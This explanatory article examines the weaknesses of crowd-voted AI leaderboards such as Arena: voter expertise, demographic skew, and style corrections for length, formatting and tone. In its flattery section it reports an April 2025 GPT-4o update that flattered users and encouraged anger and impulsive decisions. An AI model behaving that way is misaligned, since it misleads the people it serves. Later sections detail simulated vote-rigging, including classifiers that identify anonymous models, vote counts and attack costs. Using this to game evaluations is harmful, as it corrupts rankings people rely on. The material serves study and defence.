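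The individual examples are convincing, but Surge doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, or how it treated ties. If the reviewers considered only battles with a winner, 48% agreement is no better than chance. If they also counted ties, it isn't so far below the 56% in *VisionArena*, where experts agreed with each other only 59% of the time. Disagreement would also be higher in battles between closely matched models than in battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b. Surge sells human evaluation by recruited workers, so it has a commercial reason to discredit unpaid voting. The 52% is better treated as a warning that some votes reward plain errors than as an estimate of how many do.

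### Rankings from other groups of voters

Experts can check whether an arena's voters make mistakes, but voters also disagree because their tastes differ. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In the first population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second population contains ten equal groups with varied tastes, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same results in every pairing, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks the models from a to f in both. Trying the top three would give everyone in the second population their favourite model, but it would give 40% of the first population their three least favourites.

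To tell these cases apart, an arena needs to know something about who voted. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, built Showdown partly for this reason. Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that Showdown's voters are unpaid contributors who get free access to leading models. Each must verify their identity and may hold only one account.

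Scale AI's own figures only partly support its claim that its voters are representative and not limited to hobbyists. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 32% of users live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe, but 89% have a college degree and the median age is 31. Influence is spread more evenly than on early Arena, with 95% of battles coming from people who had taken part in fewer than 20. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a two-week arena for Basque speakers that drew about 1,680 participants through an open call, and most of them also had a university degree.

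In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Showdown's ranking. Two months later, Scale AI reported with some surprise that users ranked GPT-5 itself well below other models. In a March 2026 version of the ranking, GPT-5 at its default reasoning setting was 24th out of 26, while GPT-5 Chat was eighth.

Such results may not be due to different voters. Showdown interrupts people's conversations to ask them to compare their current model with a rival, so its prompts tend to be everyday ones. Only 12.4% involve coding and 4% involve reasoning. Scale AI found that versions of Claude that reason at length before answering did better on Showdown's hardest prompts, but that such prompts were too rare to raise those versions' rank. Any difference between Showdown's list and Arena's could therefore come from the voters, the prompts, the way battles begin or the corrections for style.

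A cleaner test is to compare groups of voters within the same arena, as Petrova and colleagues did with HUMAINE, an arena built by Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, grouped by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models, and then judged them on five questions. To calculate the overall ranking, the researchers weighted each group by its share of the census population, which Arena can't do because its votes are anonymous.

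Age affected the rankings most. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Some of this variation is chance, because each group made only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons. But the ethnic and political groups had samples of similar size and much smaller differences, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect of age. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

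The top place was more stable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall with a probability of 95.6%, and Prolific's *HUMAINE* says that the differences between groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the list. Arena's voters are probably younger than the public, but its ranking may still identify an outstanding model correctly for most people. The order deserves less trust further down, and also at the top when the leaders are as close as they were in November 2026.

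### Faults that voters can't see

Recruiting a balanced panel doesn't help with faults that people of every age overlook. The tenant with the broken boiler can tell whether a letter is clear and firm, but probably not whether it cites the right housing law. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of the facts in the answer.

This gives developers a weak incentive to fix factual errors. Suppose an answer with a false fact loses 80% of its battles when the voter notices the error and 50% when she doesn't. If one voter in five notices, the answer loses 56% of its battles overall. If one in ten of a model's answers contains such an error, removing them all would raise its overall win rate by 0.6 percentage points, or about 4 Arena points. If every voter noticed, removing them would add about 21 points. Probing voters strengthen the incentive when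 they ask about subjects they know well.

Code is easier to judge when voters can run it, which may explain why experts and voters agreed well in *BigCodeArena*. A program that crashes or lacks a button will lose votes. But running it once won't reveal a security hole, or a fault that appears only with unusual data. Experts may miss these too. Those in the study had ten minutes per comparison, and their agreement with voters would be just as high if both groups overlooked the same flaw.

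Some harm appears only after the vote. Bad advice about a medicine or a pension may seem helpful for weeks or years. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their site measured helpfulness and didn't cover safety. Asking voters directly about safety doesn't solve the problem. In HUMAINE, 65% of judgements on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% on the overall winner. Prolific suggests that the models may have been equally safe, or that the question didn't apply to many of the conversations. Yet health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, and participants can't know right after a chat about a symptom whether the advice was sound.

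Voters need a longer conversation to notice other faults. Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Showdown*, asked people who spoke with two voice models why they disliked the losing one. Early in a conversation, they mainly complained that the model had misheard them. From the eleventh turn onwards, complaints shifted towards the content of the answers. Few of Arena's early voters had conversations that long.

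## Length, formatting and tone as ways to win votes

Suppose the tenant receives two letters that make the same points and cite the same law. The first is a plain paragraph. The second puts the landlord's duties in a numbered list under a bold heading, and the model introduces it by praising her for standing up for herself. She reads both carefully and votes for the second. Her vote is sincere, and it may be a good one, since a landlord might find a numbered list harder to ignore. But if the second model adds formatting and praise to every answer and most voters like it, the model will rise in the ranking without getting any better at housing law.

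Without cheating, a developer can work out from past battles what voters like and train its next model accordingly. The votes will be as honest as before, but the ranking will drift further from quality the more votes presentation can win.

### The pull of presentation

Longer answers win more often. On Showdown, Scale AI found that answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. If the remaining 13% were ties, the longer answer had odds of 67 to 20, which is what a rating lead of about 210 points would give.

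That figure overstates the effect of length alone, because some models that write more also know more, and a hard question may need a long answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji avoided this problem by having crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Voters can easily see that an answer is short but often can't check its facts.

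Formatting has a similar effect on votes. On Showdown, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini tended to rank low, and they often returned plain text without Markdown, the code that produces headings, lists and bold type. When Scale AI corrected for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth.

People, like automatic judges, seem to favor structured answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human choices with those of reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people would choose. The two differed by only about 15% for structured answers to questions from Arena. They differed by more than 50% for vague or jargon-filled answers, which the reward models chose more often than people did. A developer who padded answers with jargon would therefore gain less from human voters than from reward models.

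Scale AI also noticed that voters favoured answers that took longer to load. It suspects that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, though some other feature of slow answers could explain the pattern.

### Separating style from strength

In July 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top of Arena. Nobody would have expected it near the top three on ability alone, according to *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an Interconnects newsletter article that examined the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks. Claude also refused slightly too many requests, which is a fault of substance if the requests are harmless. So the votes reflected both style and a difference that users had good reason to care about.

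The site's researchers responded the following month with a correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It starts from the Bradley-Terry formula for models A and B with strengths a and b. Dividing A's chance of winning by its chance of losing gives the odds, e^(a − b). The logarithm of the odds, known as the logit, is then just the difference in strength:

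logit P(A wins) = a − b

Style control adds one more term:

logit P(A wins) = a − b + g × (style of A − style of B)

Here "style" is a measurement of the two answers in that battle, such as their length, and g is how strongly style influences voters. A computer finds the values of g and the models' strengths that together make the recorded votes most probable. The site then ranks the models by their strengths, without the style term. If there are several style features, each has its own g, and their contributions are added together.

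The fit can separate style from substance because the style of a model's answers varies. Suppose A beats B in 56% of their battles, a lead of about 42 points. In half of those battles the answers match in style, and each model wins equally often. In the other half, A's answer is more elaborate by two units, and A wins 62%. If g is 0.25, the style difference alone predicts that 62%, so the fit rates the two models as equally strong. If A's answers had always been two units more elaborate, these battles couldn't have shown whether voters liked A's style or its substance, and g would have had to be estimated from other models.

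LMSYS chose four features: the length of the answer in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. It measured each as

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

The division makes the difference proportional to the answers' length. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their coefficients (the values of g) would be comparable.

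With g = 0.25 and a rescaled style difference of 0.5, the style term is 0.125. One unit on this scale equals about 174 Arena points, so the more elaborate answer gains about 22 points and would beat an answer from an equally strong model 53% of the time. Those 22 points are more than half of the 39 that separated the first model from the twentieth in November 2026.

The published coefficients are below, along with those from a later study that added emoji and tone. The points show what one rescaled unit of each feature is worth.

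| Feature | Coefficient, August 2024 | Points per unit | Coefficient, April 2025 | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 0.238 | 41 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.020 | 3 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.029 | 5 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.014 | 2 |
| Emoji | | | −0.004 | −1 |
| Very positive tone | | | 0.029 | 5 |
| Positive tone | | | 0.015 | 3 |
| Neutral tone | | | −0.026 | −4 |
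| Negative tone | | | −0.043 | −7 |
| Very negative tone | | | −0.003 | −1 |

Length matters far more than the other style features, but their effects are hard to separate because answers with many lists are usually long. When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, from 0.031 to 0.111. The overall correction for style is therefore more reliable than the estimates for individual features.

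The correction moved some models a long way in 2024:

| Model | Plain rank | Correcting for length | Correcting for formatting | Correcting for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leader kept its place, while three models that had tied for sixth ended up fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. On Showdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have come first without any correction, but its answers were among the longest, and it dropped to fourth once Scale AI corrected for length, formatting and loading time.

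### Llama 4 Maverick

At first Arena published the style-corrected ranks next to the plain ones. A copy of the leaderboard on the model-hosting site Hugging Face still had them in a separate column when xAI's Grok-3 topped the list. Developers advertised the plain rank, in which votes won through style counted in full.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Arena before the launch. Meta announced a score of 1417 for Maverick, and the model took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*). The version in second place was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which nobody outside Meta could download. Meta disclosed this only in fine print, which described an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality" (The Verge Today's *Meta llama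 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*).

Arena said that Meta had interpreted the site's rules in a way Arena didn't expect from a developer, and that Meta should have stated plainly that it had customised this version to please voters (statement reproduced in Willison (2025)). Arena promised to tighten its policy and add the downloadable version to the ranking. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes, so that people could judge for themselves. In these battles, the model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

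By 11 April the released version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, ranked 32nd on the list. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that it was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

Meta answered that it experimented with many versions and that this one suited chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defence that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Even so, a reader who saw "Maverick" near the top and downloaded Maverick would have got a different version.

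Meta released a different model from the chatty version that voters had ranked, so the rank misled people however good the voters' judgement was. If Meta had released the chatty version, the rank would have described a model people could use, and the only dispute would have been whether voters were right to like it. Arena has since partly addressed this problem. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after the release (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*).

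The 30-place drop from the experimental version of Maverick to the released one is probably a fair sign that presentation can matter a great deal when a developer trains for it. It doesn't measure the effect of style alone, though people often read it that way. The two versions may have differed in other ways, and the published battles compared the experimental version with rival models, not with the released version.

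Arena seems to have made style control its default in the following months. On 26 August 2025 it announced that its search leaderboard would go back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, because style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat. This exception makes sense only if style control had become standard elsewhere. Arena still says it uses style control in its ranking.

### Where the correction goes wrong

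Style control treats any association between length and votes as an effect of length. LMSYS warned that this may be wrong, because nobody assigned answer lengths at random. On a reasoning question, for example, a model that explains its steps will write a longer answer and may also reach a better result. The regression then attributes the votes won by the better result to length, and removes them from the model's score along with any votes won by length alone.

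Suppose one extra unit of length earns a model 43 points in votes, 20 for padding and 23 for useful detail. If a thorough model's answers are one unit longer, the length correction subtracts all 43 points, including the 23 it deserved. Developers can also exploit this error by cutting padding. Removing one unit of pure padding loses 20 points in votes, but the correction adds back 43, so the model's score rises by 23 points even though its answers contain the same useful detail. Readers may well welcome the shorter answers, but the gain is larger than it should be.

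Loading time raises the same problem. When Scale AI corrected for it alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh. The correction is fair if voters mistake a long wait for careful thought. But reasoning takes time, and where it improves the answer, the correction also removes credit for the improvement.

Style control also applies a single value of g to every kind of request. Someone who asks for a guide to installing software probably wants headings, but someone who types a greeting doesn't. Style control removes the same average effect from both battles. Arena's decision about search shows that this average can differ a lot between uses. Separate coefficients for each kind of task would help, but each would be estimated from fewer votes.

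LMSYS acknowledged that choosing which features count as style is partly a matter of interpretation. By the rule that quality is whatever users would still value after checking an answer and living with the result, a clear list of steps may count as quality, while a decorative heading may not. Counting the lists in an answer doesn't show whether they are useful or decorative.

The more familiar weakness is that the formula corrects only for the features it includes. Padding now gains a model little on average, because the correction cancels the votes it wins. A developer looking for easy points will then turn to features outside LMSYS's four, such as jokes, tables, compliments or a tone of complete certainty. Each can be added to the formula later, but only after someone has noticed it and found a way to measure it, and until then the votes it wins still raise the model's score.

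Arena has kept adding terms of this kind. Since March 2026 it has turned one in ten chats with a single chosen model into a battle between two randomly drawn models, and since May it has counted the votes. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so it added a term for each bias to the same equation. These are easier cases than length, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better.

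### Tone and emoji

Maverick's emoji raised the question of whether cheerfulness wins votes. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They counted the emoji in each model's responses and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's message.

Before any correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. A win rate of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 98 points. But the coefficients in the table are small, which suggests that most of this lead came from other things, such as longer answers and better models that happened to write cheerful ones. (An answer either has a given tone or doesn't, so the coefficients for tone aren't strictly comparable with the one for length.) Leaving out length and formatting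 raised the coefficient for a very positive tone from 0.029 to 0.042. Emoji had almost no effect, and if anything a slightly negative one, so they may not be why Maverick's answers won votes, even if they were the most visible thing about them.

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed when it stays polite.

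The correction changed the ranking noticeably: the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. But tone is as hard to separate from content as length is, as two sample answers in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* show. In the sample for a negative tone, a model scolds the user for giving an unnecessary detail, then gets a simple riddle about how many sisters a girl has wrong. A voter who rejected that answer may have been objecting to the mistake. In the sample for a very negative tone, a user asks when Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replies that a country can't cross a bridge and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt but correct, and a voter could prefer it for either reason.

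Chen, Chiang and colleagues planned to extend the tone correction to all of the site's categories. Arena's changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 doesn't list this change, so the public ranking may still reward a cheerful tone. The tone classes also don't measure confidence. A calm, wrong answer that expresses no doubt would count as neutral, and neither correction would remove the votes it won from people who couldn't check the facts.

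### Flattery

Flattery is a harder case because it depends on what the user said. Telling a user that her plan is excellent is useful if the plan is excellent. Researchers call excessive flattery sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes, among other forms, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects and going too far to protect the user's self-image. Most Arena users vote after a single exchange, so they rarely see a model abandon a correct answer, but it can go too far to protect their self-image in any answer about their own work or behaviour.

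The best recent evidence on arena votes comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examined battles from Arena along with two other collections of human choices. Its grading considered whether the user's claim was valid, to separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four collections.

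So Arena's voters don't seem to reward flattery across the board, and this evidence doesn't show that honest voting inevitably produces flatterers. The effect could still matter, because a small average advantage can decide the order of models that are only a few points apart. These studies also cover only how people react to the answers that models already give, so they are weaker evidence about a model that a developer has trained to please people as much as possible.

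OpenAI ran into the second problem outside any arena. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to training too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial had rated it well, and OpenAI released it.

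Those ratings came from people who knew they were using ChatGPT and judged one answer at a time, whereas arena voters choose between two. A flattering answer in an arena therefore has to beat a rival that may be more useful. But in a passage that Willison quoted, OpenAI also said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Arena is more vulnerable to that problem. ChatGPT's users saw the same flattery day after day and soon complained, but an Arena voter usually sees only one answer from a model before the site draws another pair, so she votes before the flattery becomes repetitive enough to annoy her.

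## Hidden model names and the cost of dishonest voting

The tenant who voted for the flattering letter was at least judging the letters. If the site had shown her the models' names, she might have voted for ChatGPT because she already pays for it, or against another model because she dislikes its maker. A small share of such voters can distort a ranking. If 5% of the people who see a model's answers always vote for it and the rest split evenly, the model wins 52.5% of its battles. That gives it a lead of about 17 points, nearly half the gap between first and twentieth place in November 2026.

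Hiding the names until after the vote removes most of this loyalty, because she can't see which brand she's voting for. It also makes deliberate vote manipulation harder. An employee of an AI company can't ask for a battle that includes the company's model, and can only tell that one has come up by recognising the model's writing.

### Waiting for the right model

A manipulator who can always recognise a model still has to wait for it to appear. If a site draws from 100 models with equal probability and each battle includes two of them, a given model appears in about 2% of battles. Casting 1,000 votes for that model would therefore take about 50,000 battles. At one a minute, that is 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min and colleagues (2025) counted over 190 models on Arena and put each model's share of battles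 at about 1%, so the wait there was even longer.

Some models appear in a larger share of battles. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed the site to show new and leading models more often. If a model appears in 10% of battles, a manipulator meets it five times as often as in the example, but so does everybody else. The manipulator's share of that model's votes stays about the same as their share of all votes on the site, so manipulation is harder when the site is busier.

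New models have the least protection because they have few honest votes. Arena lists a model once its score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. At 1,000 honest votes, 53 dishonest ones would make up 5% of the total. The leader in November 2026 had 4,273 votes, so reaching 5% would have taken 225 dishonest votes.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Hiding model names works only if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested this with 22 models from Arena's list. They collected the models' answers to the same prompts, then trained simple classifiers to tell one model's answers from the rest by their words. Half of the test answers came from the model in question, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On ordinary English prompts,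 the classifiers were right 92–96% of the time for seven well-known models. With the most revealing kinds of prompt, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. Even a classifier given only an answer's word count was right 67–78% of the time.

A classifier with 95% accuracy can still misdirect most of a manipulator's votes, because the target model appears in few battles. Out of 1,000 battles among 100 models, about 20 include it. A classifier that errs in 5% of battles would find 19 of those and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. The manipulator would then cast nearly three quarters of their votes in battles without the model. In the simulations by Min and colleagues, manipulation weakened as recognition got worse, and two of their strategies stopped working when the manipulator couldn't identify the models in half of the battles.

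In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took real Arena conversations, whose prompts hadn't been chosen to help identify models, and tried to name the model that wrote each answer from a list of candidates. Their method was right more than 80% of the time for open-weight models, which they could run themselves. For models available only through a company's own servers, it was right about 40–50% of the time, which is better than chance. These figures aren't comparable with the 95% above, because picking one name from a list is harder than answering yes or no about a single model.

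A developer can recognise its own model much more easily than outsiders can. As Huang and colleagues point out, the developer knows the training data and may keep a record of the model's outputs. Anonymity is therefore weakest against developers, who have the most obvious reason to cheat.

A voter can also favour a model without recognising it. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a model that is unusually good at Amharic. Someone who writes every prompt in Amharic will tend to help that model even if they vote honestly. Hiding model names doesn't prevent this, and the site can't easily tell someone doing it to help the model from an ordinary Amharic speaker.

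### A simulated attack

Huang and colleagues ran simulations on a copy of Arena's records to find out how many dishonest votes it takes to change a ranking. The records contained about 1.67 million votes from 477,322 users. Three of Arena's founders co-wrote the paper, and their team supplied the simulation software. The researchers did not submit any fake votes to the live site.

The simulated manipulator is an outsider who can type any prompt into the site, knows which models are on it and can collect each one's answers elsewhere. The manipulator recognises the target model with 95% accuracy and votes, for or against it, only when it seems to appear. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles until the model had moved as far as the manipulator wanted.

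| Model | Honest votes | Simulated move | Dishonest votes | Battles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 14,514 | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 77,509 | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
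| Llama-13b | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper's figure of roughly a thousand dishonest votes is fair for small moves near the top of the list, but the number varies a great deal. GPT-4o was hard to push down because it had so many honest votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had plenty of votes, but lifting it one place took only 322 dishonest ones, presumably because the model above it was barely ahead. Models near the bottom had fewer votes, and moving them took, on average, 30% as many dishonest votes as moving those near the top.

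These vote counts are probably too low because they seem to leave out false alarms. The manipulator casts about one vote for every 63 battles, which is roughly how often any one of 129 models would appear. False alarms at the assumed rate of 5% would add several more votes for each correct one. But the simulation used records from 2024, when the leading models had far more votes than the leader of November 2026. Today's models have fewer honest votes and smaller gaps between them, so moving them might take fewer dishonest votes if nothing else prevented it.

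Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller simulation, in which the manipulator was a developer with access to its own model's internal probabilities. When 10% of the votes were dishonest, each of the three models tested moved by more than four places. Other simulations let the manipulator vote in battles that don't include the promoted model, which can help that model by lowering its rivals' ratings.

### The price of an attack

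Huang and colleagues break the manipulator's costs into three parts:

total cost = (accounts × price of an account) + (battles × cost per battle) + cost of the classifier

On a site with no defences, a manipulator needs only one account and the battles are practically free, so the only expense is the classifier, which the researchers estimated at $440 at most. They used 200 prompts and needed 50 answers to each prompt from each of about 30 models, which cost up to $2.20 per prompt.

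Defences raise the other two costs. If a site allows 50 battles per account, the 45,000 battles that took Gemini 1.5 Pro to first place would require 900 accounts. The researchers don't estimate the total cost of attacking a defended site, but they do estimate how much one defence would add. If the site ignores repeated prompts, a manipulator has to prepare a new prompt and a new classifier for every battle, at about $2.20 each time. The same 45,000 battles would then cost about $99,000 instead of $440. That estimate assumes that a manipulator has to prepare for each prompt in order to recognise a model. Fleisig and colleagues recognised open-weight models without such preparation, so the defence may add much less to the cost for those models.

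Huang and colleagues don't think any defence can stop an opponent who can afford to hire many voters. They aim to make manipulation expensive, but every method of doing so also burdens honest users.

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost to honest users | What Arena has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-in | Posing as many people | Puts off casual visitors | Some modes require it, but people can use the site without it (April 2026) |
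| Bot checks | Voting by script | Adds delays and sometimes blocks real people | In use by January 2025, with another check on the way |
| Rate limits | Casting many votes from one account | Interrupts the keenest users | In use (March 2026) |
| Discarding answers that name the model | Asking a model who it is | Wastes votes on questions about AI models | Strengthened in July 2025 |
| Limiting repeated prompts | Reusing a prepared prompt | Gives less weight to common requests | Strengthened in July 2025 |
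| Flagging unusual voters | Always backing one model | Excludes people with unusual tastes | In use by January 2025 |

Recent pages on Arena's site confirm the log-in rules and rate limits, and its changelog lists the July 2025 changes. In its current policy, Arena doesn't mention bot checks or flagging unusual voters, though it says it may adjust how often models appear to protect "leaderboard integrity". Arena may well still use both defences and prefer not to describe them. In LMSYS (2024), Arena promised to publish its method for identifying anomalous users. Publishing the method lets outsiders check that Arena isn't discarding inconvenient votes, but it also shows manipulators what to avoid.

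### Accounts and limits

Requiring log-in does the most to make accounts harder for a manipulator to obtain, because each one needs an email address or a phone number, while an honest user already has both. But people may behave differently once a site knows who they are. The tenant may not want a dispute with her landlord linked to her Google account, so she might ask about something harmless instead, or not visit at all. Arena compromises by letting people use the site without an account and offering higher limits to those who sign up.

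Some smaller arenas are stricter. TTS Arena, which compares synthetic voices, accepts votes only from people whose Hugging Face account is at least 30 days old. Visitors must also listen to enough of both clips before they can vote, which also discourages careless votes. Under the site's rules (*Voting*), a vote changes the public ratings only if the voter used a sentence from the site's own pool without editing it. This defeats prompts written to identify a particular model, but the arena also loses the open-ended prompts that make an arena hard to prepare for.

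Arena (2026) limits both how often a person can use each model and how often they can chat overall. Huang and colleagues suggest basing such limits on how much honest people use the site, for example by setting them at the median. A median limit would interrupt up to half of honest users, including the regulars who supply a large share of the votes. It would also fit poorly with Arena's FAQ, which invites visitors to submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

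Filtering out answers that name the model burdens honest users less, but someone who honestly asks for a comparison of Claude and Gemini may still cast a vote that doesn't count. Without the filter, recognizing a model would be trivial, since asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time for every model that Huang and colleagues tested.

### Spotting a dishonest voter

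Vote manipulation leaves a pattern that a site can look for. Suppose ordinary voters choose a model in 55% of its battles. An honest voter then has a 0.55²⁰ chance, or about one in 156,000, of picking it 20 times out of 20. But an honest voter who votes on it only four times has a 9% chance of picking it every time. Like the search for careless voters, this check therefore works much better on regular visitors than on people who vote only a few times.

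Huang and colleagues built a test on this principle. It calculates how probable a person's whole voting record would be if they shared ordinary voters' preferences, then compares that with thousands of simulated honest records. The test flags anyone whose record is less probable than 99% of the simulated ones. It can therefore flag up to 1% of honest voters, which would be about 4,800 of the 477,322 people in the records. The true number could be higher, because the calculation uses one set of preferences for all honest people. For example, the test may flag an honest Briton over 55 who keeps voting against young Americans' favourite model.

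In the simulations, the test caught manipulators who voted at random in battles without their model. It failed against those who followed the public ranking in those battles, because their votes resembled everyone else's. The researchers proposed publishing a slightly false ranking, so that manipulators who copied its errors would reveal themselves while honest voters would still choose the answers they preferred. Larger errors made manipulators easier to catch but also put more models in the wrong place on the list. For a site whose product is the ranking, that harm seems to outweigh the benefit, at least while the gaps between models are only a few points. Arena has not said that it uses this method.

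### Manipulation of live rankings

All of the attacks so far used copies of old data, and the evidence of manipulation on live sites is much weaker. When Huang and colleagues published their paper, Arena said that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. That statement is some evidence, because Arena can see voting patterns that outsiders can't, but it can only report what it has noticed. An anonymous forum user has since been widely quoted as claiming to have voted on Arena by script and won thousands of dollars by betting on the result. Arena maintained that its defences would have filtered out such votes, but neither account proves what happened.

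3D Arena, a much smaller site that ranks models for generating 3D objects, provides a clearer case. In *Preventing cheating*, dylanebert reports that some users had tried to skew votes against certain models, and that the site had removed those users from the count. The attempts came to light after the site had recently begun to require authentication for voting. The note doesn't give the number of votes or their effect on the ranking, so it isn't evidence that the manipulation succeeded.

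RoboArena, which compares programs that control robots, is a more doubtful example. In June 2026 its maintainers reported some evidence of benchmark manipulation and said they had taken steps to protect the ranking (Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). They didn't specify in the announcement whether the suspected manipulation involved dishonest votes.

AI companies are no longer the only ones with a motive to manipulate Arena. Castle, a firm that sells bot detection, reports in *will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* that people can bet on Polymarket on which company will top Arena's text ranking on 31 December 2026. Someone with a large enough bet could profit from changing the order of two closely matched models, even without working for either developer.

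A fixed deadline also weakens any defence that works by removing bad votes later. In June 2026, Spotify deleted more than 500,000 streams of a song that it considered artificial, and the song fell from first to fourth on Spotify's daily American chart. By then the betting site Kalshi had already paid those who bet on the song reaching first place, and they kept the money. Castle found no public proof that anyone had bought the streams to win a bet.

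## How the scoring formula spreads the effect of a few votes or entries

When the tenant votes for one of her two letters, the scores of models that wrote neither letter also shift slightly, because Arena calculates all the scores together. A manipulator can therefore change a model's score without waiting for that model to appear, and a developer can change its model's rank by adding other models.

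### Votes on other pairs

Suppose model A has met only model C and has won 60% of their battles, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts A 70 points above C. Voters then begin to prefer C to model D, and C's score rises by 10 points. A's score also rises by 10 points without any new votes on A, because its old wins now count as wins over a stronger opponent. A rival that has never met C or D may keep the same score, which would leave A 10 points further ahead or closer to catching up. Real models have met dozens of others, so a single vote changes their scores very little, but a manipulator can cast many votes.

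Min and colleagues designed an attack that uses this effect and simulated it on about 1.7 million past Arena votes covering 129 models. Their manipulator recognises both models in every battle and can vote for either one, call a tie or abstain. For each option, a program recalculates the scores and measures how much closer the promoted model gets to the model one place above it. The manipulator picks the option that helps the promoted model most, even when that model is not in the battle. A version that takes less computation estimates the changes from the published scores alone.

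The researchers compared this with a manipulator who votes only when the promoted model appears. The gains below are averages for six models that started around 92nd place, and they assume that the manipulator always identifies models correctly.

| Battles the manipulator sees | Gain from voting only on the promoted model | Gain from voting on any pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 place | 5 places |
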